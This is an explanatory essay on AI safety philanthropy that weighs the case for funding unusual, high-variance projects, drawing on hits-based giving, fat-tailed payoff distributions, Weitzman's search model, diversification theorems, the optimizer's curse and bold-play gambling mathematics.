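# High-variance projects and fat-tailed payoffs in AI safety funding

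## The argument for funding unusual AI safety projects

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Philanthropists fund much of the work done outside AI companies and governments, and they rely on grantmakers to investigate proposals and recommend or decide which ones to fund. Grantmakers have to choose how much to favor work that will probably produce something modest over work that will probably produce nothing but might matter enormously. Foundations have argued about this choice for decades. The argument is sharper in AI safety because some people in the field believe that extinction is the default outcome, perhaps within several years.

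*Let's fund weird AI safety projects* argues that funders should take more risk. The 2026 post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates. It says that funders spend as though business will go on as usual, which doesn't fit what many people in the field say they believe. The post and its comments discuss raising human intelligence, buying out the chokepoints in the supply of computing power, working through churches, and protecting whistleblowers, even by physically defending and relocating them. The post presents these ideas as illustrations, without claiming that any of them is practical or useful, and says that better ones probably exist.

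### What a grant buys, and who pays

Grants in this field mostly pay for people's time. A small grant supports one researcher for some months, while a large one starts or sustains an organisation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* carries a notice from Jacob Arbeid, a founding member of the UK's AI Safety Institute. A grant from the blog's own programme lets him work full-time on a new safety lab that will rely heavily on AI agents, and he is starting with evaluations. The blog's *Open Thread 441* announces a $1 million round from the platform grantmaking.ai, in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, enough for 20 to 200 projects.

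Evaluations test what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. They are among the most ordinary AI safety projects. People know how to run them, funders can understand the results, and a successful one helps a company or regulator make a better-informed decision. Human intelligence amplification is a more unusual project, which aims to make people smarter so that they can solve problems the field can't solve now. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* suggests that enhancement could help with both hard mathematics and political coordination, though mainly through enhanced adults, since advanced AI may arrive before any enhanced children grow up. Nobody knows whether enhancement would work in time, but if it did, its effect could be far larger than that of any set of evaluations.

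Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety and mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn of Skype largely finances, asks outside recommenders to judge applications. One recommender, Zvi (2025), reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that even though he worked well beyond the required hours, he could not seriously investigate every exciting application and had to rely on heuristics. Manifund, a website where projects publicly ask for money, gives budgets to individual "regrantors" who decide for themselves what to fund.

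Newer donors are also arriving. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies among the sources of safety funding. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects those employees to find that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington can use their windfalls. If he is right, donors may seem timid partly because there are too few groups to fund.

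### The argument, step by step

The post starts with a charge of inconsistency that rests on two estimates people in the field routinely ask one another for. One is p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* introduces it to general readers as "a nerdy way" of putting the question. Survival probability is one minus p(doom). The other estimate is a person's timelines, meaning how soon they expect AI to transform the world or surpass people at most work.

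Neither estimate comes from a record of past cases, and plenty of people distrust them. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay whose two writers disclaim any special knowledge of AI, argues that readers should see the actual pathways to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind such seemingly precise claims, before giving them weight. That demand is reasonable, but it does little to weaken the charge of inconsistency, which requires only that funders hold a high p(doom) and short timelines, whether or not they should. A grantmaker who expects transformative AI in four years should be able to explain why they are funding a research programme that will mature in ten. In the post's thought experiment, it is 2029, events have gone roughly as in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, and you consider whether what you did in 2026 looks sane.

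A weaker version of the argument, for readers with a lower p(doom), is that some timeline must be short enough, or some p(doom) high enough, to justify at least thinking about radical projects. This is hard to deny, but it gives a funder whose p(doom) is 5% no particular reason to fund them.

The next premise is that most current safety work will not help. The author describes this as a not very unpopular model of the world and doesn't try to prove it. It is a stronger claim than many people worried about AI would make. Kevin Zhu, who founded the research mentorship programme Algoverse and would like to see AI development paused, told Shapira in *He Leads a Top AI Research Program* that present alignment methods (methods for making AI systems do what people intend) do not scale and may fail on more intelligent systems. But he would not agree that safety researchers are all heading in the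 wrong direction. This difference matters a good deal to the argument, because moving money away from ordinary work loses nothing if that work is useless, but if it has a modest chance of helping, every bold grant has to beat that chance.

Suppose that ordinary and unusual projects alike will probably achieve nothing. The author still prefers some unusual ones because their results vary more, so their upside tail, the range of rare and extremely good results, is longer and fatter. Whether this is a good reason depends on the distinction between expected value and variance.

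Expected value is the average result of a choice, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) relays an example from his colleague Jacob Tsimerman, who left mathematical research for AI safety in 2026 and founded an institute for mathematicians who want to work on it. If they can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, or one thousandth of the world's population. But nobody can measure that 0.1% beforehand, and a figure like eight million makes almost any safety project look worthwhile on its own. A grantmaker with a fixed budget needs to know which projects lower the risk more than others.

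Variance measures how widely the possible results spread around their average. *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's account of its own approach, compares two $1 million grants. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, but the first has no spread, while the second has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1,500. A risk-neutral funder, one who ranks choices by expected value alone, has no preference between them.

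High variance alone is not a reason to fund a project. A long upside tail helps only if it raises the average payoff, which depends on both how likely the extreme successes are and how large. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme results are common enough to supply much of the total. The post asks whether the world would be radically better if some evaluation project succeeded, and whether it would be if intelligence amplification did. Those questions address how valuable success would be but leave out how likely it is.

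A project can be unlikely to succeed even if each stage sounds plausible. On Manifund, a supporter of a proposed guide for AI whistleblowers argues that it is worth trying because it has a small chance of a big impact for limited funding. The applicants' plan has about six stages, from publishing the guide and making it known in the right circles, through a whistleblower coming forward and leaking information, to citizens and officials in several countries changing their minds. If each stage had a 50% chance of success, the whole plan would succeed about 1.6% of the time. That might still be an excellent use of a small grant, but a funder has to estimate the combined odds to judge whether it is.

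Unusual projects can do unusual harm, but the post argues that extinction limits the downside. The worst result of an unusual project is that everyone dies, which is also roughly the worst result of a normal one and, on this view, what will happen anyway. If p(doom) is 95%, a harmful project can lower the probability of survival by at most five percentage points, while a helpful one could in principle raise it by 95. If p(doom) is 5%, these limits are reversed. The post applies the same reasoning to reputational damage, arguing that extinction is the default whether the field looks foolish or keeps its good name.

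The author concludes that funders should move some money to bold projects, but doesn't ask them to abandon ordinary work. The author also concedes that desperate measures aren't necessarily useful and may backfire, because desperation can impair people's judgement. But the author doesn't think grantmakers have calculated that bold projects would do net harm. In the author's opinion, these projects go without serious discussion because they don't seem normal to grantmakers, who haven't taken in their own stated beliefs about how little time is left.

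This is a claim about other people's motives, and the evidence for it is that grantmakers first ignored the possibility that human-level AI might come soon, then AI governance, then the activism of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. These three delays are some evidence, but they are all cases where the author thinks the neglected idea turned out to be right. A fair test would also count the strange ideas that grantmakers were right to ignore. Ideas can also lack funding without being strange. For example, *ai safety landscape and strategic gap* finds that the field needs more advocacy, and its leading suggestions include talking to policy-makers and drafting legislation, which would be conventional in most other causes.

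### Hits-based giving

The field's largest funder has publicly agreed with much of the complaint for a decade. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organisation was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail", provided the expected value was high enough. He called this hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few enormous successes will make up for the failures.

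Karnofsky gave three reasons for funding bold projects. First, some past philanthropic projects had very large effects, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. Second, philanthropists don't answer to voters or shareholders, so they can tolerate failures that a government or company could not. Third, venture capital already works this way, with a few investments producing most of the returns. Karnofsky acknowledged possible survivorship bias, since nobody knows how many gambles failed for each famous success. He also noted that he chose his examples for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good, which is a significant limitation in an argument for bold projects.

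On his account, a hits-based funder does not require strong evidence, defer to experts or avoid controversy. It even accepts looking overconfident and underinformed, and some real risk of being so.

The current version keeps the core of this argument and adds that higher-risk opportunities are "structurally neglected". Coefficient Giving reasons that if an idea has strong evidence, expert consensus and obvious appeal, somebody is probably funding it already, so a funder adds value by backing ideas that others find weird. The successes it highlights, none of which is an AI safety grant, are machine learning for protein design, campaigns for more housing, and corporate campaigns for farm animals.

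AI safety may neglect bold projects less than the post suggests, or not at all. In one unusual project in July 2026, nearly 60 content creators moved into a Berkeley conference centre for a month, rent-free, on condition that each posted a video every day or left. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, paid part of the bill.

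Some insiders do complain, though, that funders pass over unusual work. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* says that Karnofsky's old organisation relies too much on legible signals of merit and misses "weird but actually highly impactful stuff", while granting that it probably does more good than harm. In *why i funded pibbss*, a Manifund regrantor who donated to the research programme PIBBSS worries that it is drifting from speculative work towards mainstream research on the inner workings of AI models, a shift that might make it easier to fund. One commenter on the LessWrong post reports finding no funder for an attempt to build a detailed model of a particular person's mind, which would serve as a judge of an AI's values. These are anecdotes, some of them from people who wanted the money, and rejected applicants seldom learn whether the funder found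 their idea too strange, too weak, or a better fit for another funder.

A funder that wants to back risky projects with large potential payoffs may still screen them out. *How to turn money into AI safety?* describes how a funder who wants to avoid pointless grants ends up checking credentials, reading past work and asking outside experts. These steps are sensible, but they tend to favour safe bets. Coefficient Giving's rules have some of this effect, because it looks for strong track records and tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs. An evaluation team can meet those conditions much more easily than somebody with a new idea about human intelligence.

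Some people in the field doubt that more boldness would help. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that job and funding incentives work against ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research responded by asking which ambitious directions he meant. Shlegeris was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work, but he thought that mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, had probably been bad for the field. In his view, it absorbed people who could have done something better, and its air of ambition made the research worse.

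Coefficient Giving also has a reason for caution that is consistent with hits-based giving. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and failed bets can do real harm, so it sometimes chooses the safer grant even when the riskier one has a higher estimated value. Before making an ambitious grant, it considers how much damage the project could do if badly misguided, and it looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable. The LessWrong author thinks the worst case is coming anyway, but a funder that doesn't believe this could fully accept hits-based giving and still turn down most of the weird projects.

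## Theory: how fat-tailed payoffs change the choice of grants

The argument for bold projects holds only if a few extreme successes supply much of the total payoff. That depends on how quickly results become rarer as they get larger.

In a thin-tailed distribution, results become rare very quickly as they get further from the average. The standard example is the normal distribution, or bell curve, which roughly describes adult height. About one result in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the average, and about one in a billion lies more than six above. No single person is tall enough to change the average height of a crowd by much.

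The usual model of a fat-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible payoff is 1, the chance that a project's payoff exceeds x is 1/x^α, where α (alpha) is the tail index. A smaller α means a fatter tail. Doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, which is about 2.8 when α is 1.5, whether x goes from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million.

If payoffs follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and tail exponent α, a fraction q of projects have payoffs above q^(−1/α). When α is above 1, the average payoff among those projects is α/(α−1) times that threshold, and the average across all projects is α/(α−1). The top fraction q of projects therefore supplies q × q^(−1/α), or q^(1−1/α), of the total payoff. The top 1% supply about 5% of the total when α is 3, 22% when α is 1.5, and 66% when α is 1.1.

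At α = 1.1 the average payoff is 11, but the median is only about 1.9, and just 7% of projects beat the average. Someone who looked at a handful of projects from such a field would probably think it much less valuable than it is.

When α is 1 or below, the average is infinite. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, compare this case with the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds 1 to the average. The average of past results never settles down, because a new record eventually raises it.

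Real payoffs have a ceiling, so their average is finite. An AI safety project can't raise the probability of survival above 100%, for example. But the average still depends on where the ceiling is, even though no funder has ever come near it. With α = 1, the average is about 15 if payoffs can't exceed a million and about 22 if they can't exceed a billion.

Charitable projects may not have tails this fat. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post that applies ideas from venture capital to giving, cites Toby Ord's analysis of global health, in which the best intervention was about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. It also cites Brian Tomasik, who doubts that most charities differ by more than a factor of 10 to 100. He thinks that indirect effects may make up most of a charity's value, and that somebody else would often have funded an outstanding opportunity anyway. Ord's figures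 are also estimates, and errors in estimates usually make the spread between projects look wider than it is.

### A hundred safe grants and a hundred bold ones

Suppose a funder can make a hundred safe grants, each yielding 1 unit of good. For the same money, the funder could make a hundred bold grants, each with a 1% chance of yielding 150 units and a 99% chance of yielding nothing. The safe grants yield 100 units in total. The bold grants yield a total of 150 on average, so a risk-neutral funder prefers them. But there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that all hundred bold grants fail.

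Now suppose the funder was too optimistic and the true chance of a hit is 0.5%. The bold grants then yield 75 on average, less than the safe ones.

| Outcome of 100 bold grants | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No hits, total 0 | 37% | 61% |
| One hit, total 150 | 37% | 30% |
| Two or more hits, total 300 or more | 26% | 9% |
| Average total | 150 | 75 |

The funder can't easily tell from experience which column describes the real world. If they start out thinking the two are equally likely, they should still give the good column a 38% chance after a hundred failures. If one of the hundred grants is a hit, they should raise it to only 55%. Telling the two apart with about a 5% chance of error either way would take roughly 3,000 grants. The grantmaking.ai round that Astral Codex Ten announced will fund at most 200.

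This makes it hard to hold a hits-based funder to account, because luck could explain either a hundred grants without a success or a single famous success.

The size of a hit matters as much as its probability, since halving either one halves the average payoff. If a hit is only twice as good as the safe option, a funder has to succeed half the time to do as well on average. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* describes how Rethink Priorities, a research group, compared funding vaccine research with donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity with unusually strong evidence behind it, in 2018. The smallpox, malaria and rotavirus vaccines did better than the charity, but only by a factor of about two if 60% of people received them. The factor was 30 for the complete eradication of smallpox. Four of the seven vaccine programmes did considerably worse than the charity.

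A funder who makes few grants is also likely to get no hits. Lewars (2026), in *Donors are holding AI wealth at enormous risk*, assumes a 4% hit rate, taken from venture capital, and calculates that a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of getting no hits. At that rate, a donor would have to make 74 grants to have a 95% chance of at least one hit. Lewars, who advises donors, recommends giving through funds that make many grants, and discloses that he runs one.

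Making more grants protects the donor from ending up with nothing, but it doesn't raise the average return on each dollar. One commenter asked Lewars why donors shouldn't give everything to the opportunity with the highest expected value. Lewars said he would still back a spread of opportunities. But a risk-neutral donor should keep giving to the top opportunity until it has no good use for more money, or until the donor stops trusting the estimate that ranked it first.

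### When a wide spread of outcomes pays

A risk-neutral funder gains nothing from variance alone. Variance becomes valuable if the funder can see a project's results before deciding whether to keep funding it, because they can continue the projects that do well and lose only what they spent on trying the others.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) works out what to do in this situation, using a model in which a searcher faces a set of closed boxes. Each box costs something to open, and the searcher knows the probability of each possible reward but not which one is inside. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps only the best reward found.

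Weitzman's solution gives every box a reservation value (he called it a reservation price), which is the certain reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. The searcher should open boxes in order from the highest reservation value to the lowest, and stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The searcher can calculate a box's reservation value without knowing anything about the other boxes.

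A box that contains a reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise has a reservation value of (pR − c)/p, where c is the cost of opening it. This is the expected net gain divided by the probability of success. Suppose every box costs 1 to open. A box that is certain to contain 10 has a reservation value of 9. A box with a 10% chance of containing 50 has an expected net gain of 4 and a reservation value of 40, so the searcher should open it first, even though its average reward is half as large.

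The order makes little difference in this example. Starting with the bold box is worth 12.1 on average and starting with the safe one is worth 12, because a searcher who opens the bold box first has a 10% chance of not having to open the safe one. Having the bold box available matters more, since it raises the expected value from 9 with the safe box alone to about 12, even though the bold box alone is worth only 4.

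In Weitzman's example, a research department is choosing between two technologies and will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 55 or 100 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker, with a higher average payoff and less variance, so the department should choose alpha if it can develop only one. But if it can develop them in sequence, it should start with omega, because success would make alpha unnecessary. Weitzman concludes that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation".

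This is probably the best theoretical argument for funding unusual projects, but it relies on assumptions that many grants don't satisfy. One such assumption is that only the best result counts. That makes sense for two technologies that do the same job, or for rival research programmes when the funder will eventually put most of the money into one. It makes less sense for a whistleblower guide and a set of evaluations, which could both help and whose benefits would add up.

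The test also has to be cheap and informative. Suppose that each of the hundred bold grants could begin with a pilot that cost a tenth of the full grant and always revealed whether the project would be a hit. Even with a 0.5% hit rate, the funder would spend about 10.5 units of money on average, including the full grants to the successful projects, and get 75 units of good in return, while the safe grants return one unit of good per unit of money. A funder with pilots this good should be very bold. But six months of work on human intelligence amplification may provide almost no evidence about whether it will succeed in ten years, in which case a pilot would barely help the funder decide whether to make the full grant.

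Under Weitzman's rule, a searcher has no reason to fear a bad result because they can discard it. Changing how a box's outcomes are distributed below its reservation value doesn't change that value. Some AI safety projects, however, could do harm that nobody can discard. One commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* pointed out that, unlike a prospector, who can't find a negative amount of gold, a grantmaker can accidentally increase the chance of an existential catastrophe.

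Weitzman does allow for one kind of harm in a footnote. Opening a box might cause an accident that wipes out all rewards and ends the search. If the bold box in the earlier example carried a 10% chance of such an accident, its reservation value would fall from 40 to about 18. If the chance were 24% or more, the searcher should start with the safe box.

Weitzman says that a binding deadline, like a limit on the number of boxes, moves the best strategy towards less risky ones. Short timelines leave fewer chances to try something, see it fail and move on, although people who hold them often cite them as a reason to fund bold projects. Short timelines might still favour variance for other reasons, for example if only a very large success could reach the goal. A funder may also want some benefits during the search, and Weitzman notes that this can justify starting with a cheap, low-risk project.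 Evaluations fit this description quite well, since a company can use the results while slower research continues.

*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) changes another assumption by letting the searcher take a box without opening it first. The searcher saves the cost of opening the box but risks being disappointed by what is inside, and the best order for opening boxes may then differ from Weitzman's. Funders do something similar when they give a large grant to an organisation they already trust.

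### Spreading money across projects

Dividing money among many projects (diversification) normally reduces variance without changing the average. If a hundred independent projects have the same finite variance, the standard deviation of their average result is a tenth of that of one project. A risk-averse funder prefers the lower variance, while a risk-neutral one is indifferent. Chen, Hu and colleagues show that this holds generally when payoffs are independent, share the same distribution and have a finite mean. Among funders who choose by expected utility (the average of how much they value each outcome), only risk-averse ones always prefer more diversification.

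This rule fails when tails are extremely fat. Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, found that diversification lowers value at risk when losses have moderately fat tails but raises it when the tails are extremely fat. Value at risk is the loss that an investor will exceed only with some small, fixed probability.

*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves a stronger result for Pareto variables with an infinite mean, which are those with an α of 1 or less. The average of several independent variables with the same α is more likely than a single one to exceed any given level above the minimum, a relationship called first-order stochastic dominance. If the variables are losses, an insurer is better off with one catastrophic risk than with equal shares in several. If they are gains, anyone who prefers more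 money to less is better off spreading their money across several, whether or not they are risk-averse.

The reason is easier to see with two projects. A funder who splits the money equally between them has two chances of a big success instead of one. But only half the money is in each, so a project has to do twice as well to produce the same total, which divides its chance of doing so by 2^α. If α is below 1, 2^α is less than 2, so the extra chance more than makes up for the smaller share. If α is 1, these two effects cancel, but the funder still gains from the cases where both projects do fairly well. In this case, a single project has a 10% chance of returning more than 10, while the average of two has an 11.5% chance.

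If α is above 1, diversification makes both very high and very low average payoffs less likely. It can't improve the odds at every payoff level, because the expected payoff stays the same.

Chen, Hu and colleagues extended the theorem to compare more and less diversified portfolios, and found that equal shares are best. They suggest this could explain why venture capital firms invest in so many start-ups even though they aren't especially risk-averse. The result still holds if each project has only a small chance of producing anything, which is closer to how people describe bold grants.

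The theorem is fragile in other ways. With the St. Petersburg lottery, the average of two tickets is better than a single ticket at every payoff level, but the average of three isn't. It falls below 8 with a probability of about 76%, compared with 75% for a single ticket. A ceiling on payoffs makes the mean finite, so the full result no longer holds, but part of it survives if the ceiling is high enough. For example, if no project can return more than 1,000, an equal split between two projects is still at least as good as a 75–25 split for every total up to 250. Ibragimov and Walden likewise found in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that their results for losses carry over to bounded risks, as long as the possible losses cover a wide enough range.

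These theorems give a funder a reason to make many bold grants instead of one, if the tail is fat enough. They don't show that bold grants are better than safe ones. If bold projects have extremely fat tails on both sides, the advice conflicts, because the theorem for gains supports funding many independent projects and the theorem for losses supports funding few.

Projects also have to be reasonably independent, although Chen, Hu and colleagues prove their result for one kind of shared shock. Ten AI safety projects that all assume governments will agree to a pause could all fail together if governments don't agree.

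### The optimizer's curse

All of these calculations assume the probabilities and payoffs are known. A real funder has to estimate them, and the project with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose ten projects are each worth 10, and a grantmaker's estimates follow a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 14.6, but the grantmaker who funds that project gets only 10. With a hundred projects, the highest estimate will average about 17.5, so looking at more applications makes the disappointment worse. Smith and Winkler introduced this as the optimizer's curse in 2006, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) recounts. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model performs well on the data used to build it but worse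 on new data.

Professional researchers make this mistake too. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* on using data to choose policies. All but two estimated the policies' benefits with a method whose estimates the winner's curse inflates. Bastani et al. showed that this method can produce large, spurious benefits even when all the usual justifications for it hold.

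The curse is worst where estimates are noisiest, so it particularly affects bold projects. Suppose that projects in some field are worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A grantmaker estimates that an evaluation project is worth 2, with a typical error of 0.5, and that an intelligence amplification project is worth 5, with a typical error of 3. If project values and errors both follow bell curves, the sensible correction is to pull each estimate towards the average of 1, and to pull harder when the error is larger. This gives 1.8 for the evaluation project and 1.4 for the amplification project. The grantmaker should therefore fund the evaluation project, even though the initial estimate for the amplification project was more than twice as high.

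The conclusion of this example depends on the assumption that true values follow a bell curve, which makes a project worth 5 almost impossible. Such projects do exist in a fat-tailed field, so a very high estimate deserves more credit there. But estimates of bold projects also tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, so much of the correction is still needed. Suppose true payoffs follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). A project with a very high estimate will then have a median true value of about 60% of that estimate. If the typical error is a factor of three, the median is about a quarter of the estimate.

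The curse doesn't always change which project a funder should choose. If the estimates are equally noisy and the projects come from the same pool, the correction lowers the high estimates without changing their order. *Valuing Winners* finds that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker wants, and that choosing the highest estimate can be a good rule for minimising regret. The correction can change the order when a funder compares a rough guess about an unusual project with a careful estimate of an ordinary one. This theory supports Coefficient Giving's wariness of its own estimates.

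### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

The dispute is harder to settle when the probability is tiny and the payoff enormous. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, argued that donors shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally, even unbiased ones. He later made the case for hits-based giving. His 2011 argument was much like the correction for noisy estimates above. A donor should combine any estimate with a prior, meaning what they believed about such opportunities beforehand, and give the prior more weight the rougher the estimate is. On this reasoning, a huge expected value that comes from multiplying a guessed probability by a huge payoff is so rough that it should hardly influence the donor.

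This argument is mainly about where the numbers come from. *On expected utility, part 2* defends using expected value when the numbers are reliable. It compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which has an expected value of ten lives. Someone who takes the gamble will probably save nobody, but the essay gives three reasons to take it anyway.

One argument for preferring a small chance of saving many people to saving one for certain uses a chain of coin flips. Most people would choose a coin flip to save five people over saving one for certain. Suppose they also think a coin flip to save twice as many people is at least as good as saving any given number for certain. Seven such flips in a row turn one certain life into a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is more likely to succeed and saves more people, so it must also be better than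 saving one for certain.

Another imagines an urn with 100 numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. Bob, one of the 1,000, has no reason to prefer being saved by ball 1 over ball 2, since they are equally likely to be drawn. So we can move Bob to ball 2, and keep moving people until each ball saves ten. Everyone still has a 1% chance of being saved, but now exactly ten people are certain to be saved.

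The last reason, which I suspect is the most persuasive for a charity, is that everyone in danger would want the rescuer to take the gamble. If 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living. The gamble gives each a 1% chance.

The essay acknowledges that this reasoning can go too far. If an outcome's value has no limit, then for any certain good and any probability, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Philosophers call this fanaticism. The essay treats it as a red flag and a reason to be interested in bounded utility functions, which cap how much any outcome can count. It also says that its examples are highly simplified, and that people who hesitate to use such calculations in practice may be noticing something real, such as how much their probabilities would change if they learned more.

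One commenter similarly worried that in a real emergency the 1% could easily be a mistake, whereas a rescuer who is 99.9% sure of saving somebody must have a clear reason to think so. For that reason, the commenter thought saving the one life might well be right. When the commenter imagined being sure that the probability was 1%, the gamble became the obvious choice. Karnofsky's argument and the essay's are mostly compatible, since a funder can accept gambles with known odds and still distrust made-up probabilities.

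The case for an AI safety grant depends on the chance that the grant changes the outcome, so a high p(doom) is not enough on its own. Gowers's example puts this chance at 0.1%, which gives eight million expected lives saved. If the true chance were 0.001%, the expected number would be about 80,000.

The value of avoiding extinction matters much less when a funder is choosing between two AI safety projects. Both aim to prevent extinction, so that value multiplies both expected payoffs and cancels out of the comparison. Suppose that an ordinary project will certainly raise the probability of survival by 0.1 percentage points, and a bold one has a 1% chance of raising it by ten points. Their expected values are equal. If the bold project's chance is actually 0.1%, the ordinary project is ten times better, however valuable the future is.

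## Theory: when high risk or little time favours variance

The last example measured projects by the percentage points they add to the probability of survival, and on that measure a risk-neutral funder doesn't care about spread. But most projects affect that probability indirectly, by changing things such as how well researchers understand AI systems, how carefully companies behave, or how long governments delay a dangerous model. A wider spread in those things can raise or lower the probability of survival even if their average stays the same.

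### A threshold the world has to clear

Suppose all of these things add up to one number, the safety margin. The world survives if the margin is above zero when advanced AI arrives, and otherwise everyone dies. Nobody knows the margin beforehand, but it follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ (sigma). The probability of survival is then Φ(m/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

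| Mean margin | Survival if σ = 1 | Survival if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 84% | 75% |

A wider spread makes survival four times as likely if the mean is −2, because the world then survives only if things go much better than expected. If the mean is +1, everyone dies only if things go worse than expected, and a wider spread makes that more likely.

A funder who wants variance in the first case is still risk-neutral, because they rank choices by the probability of survival alone. They want a wide spread because a margin of −0.1 is as fatal as a margin of −5. Companies about to run out of money can be in the same position. In a story startup founders like to tell, the head of FedEx took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered a $24,000 fuel bill that the $5,000 could not have paid.

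*Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) treats risk as the variance of a sports team's final score, and concludes that a team with a lower expected score than its opponent should accept more variance even if this lowers its expected score further. Likewise, in the first row of the table, widening the spread from 1 to 1.5 would slightly raise the chance of survival even if it also lowered the mean margin from −2 to −2.9.

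However, no ordinary grant changes the spread that much. Suppose a project's effect on the margin is independent of everything else and averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It raises σ from 1 to about 1.005, which raises survival from 2.28% to 2.33% when the mean is −2. A funder would need 125 independent projects of this size to raise σ to 1.5. A safe project that adds exactly 0.01 to the margin would raise survival by as much as the risky one. If the risky project were a tenth of the size, its variance would raise survival by only a hundredth as much, so for small grants the average effect matters far more than the spread.

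Bold projects do much better if they have a long upside tail and little downside. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of adding 4 to the margin and otherwise does nothing. If the margin has a mean of −2 and a spread of 1, the project raises the probability of survival by about 0.95 percentage points. A project certain to add 0.04, the same average, raises it by only 0.22 points, because an improvement of 0.04 is nearly always too small to matter, while adding 4 would rescue a world heading for disaster. If the mean is +1 instead, the certain project raises the probability by 0.95 points and the bold one by only 0.16, because the bold project would mostly succeed in cases where the world was going to survive anyway.

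### Bold play

The best-known mathematics of desperate risk-taking comes from gambling. In the 1960s Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who has to reach a fixed sum by betting at unfavourable odds. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* recounts their proof that the gambler should always use a strategy they called bold play, which is to stake everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less.

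Say the gambler has $25, needs $100, and bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where red wins 18 times in 38. Under bold play, the gambler stakes all $25 and, after a win, all $50. The gambler wins both bets, and so reaches $100, 22% of the time. A gambler who stakes $1 at a time reaches $100 only 0.03% of the time, or about once in 2,900 attempts.

This difference comes from the casino's edge, which averages 1/19 of every dollar staked. The bold gambler stakes about $49 in total, while the cautious one stakes about $474 and loses nearly all of the original $25 to the edge. At a fair table with no time limit, both would have a 25% chance of reaching $100. The analogy therefore suits an AI safety field that loses ground with every round of ordinary work, perhaps because AI companies advance faster than safety researchers. If ordinary work gains ground and there is enough time, being far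 from the goal isn't a reason for bold play.

With favourable odds and enough time, small bets are best. If red won 20 times in 38, a gambler staking $1 at a time would reach $100 about 93% of the time, compared with 28% under bold play. But the gambler would need about 1,290 bets on average to reach $100 or go broke. If the casino closed after two spins, $1 bets could never reach $100, while bold play would still do so 28% of the time.

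In Weitzman's search problem, a deadline moved the searcher towards safer boxes instead. The searcher keeps the best reward found, however small, whereas a gambler who finishes $1 short of the target, with $99, has failed. Short timelines therefore favour boldness when only a large success will do, but caution when smaller successes are worth having.

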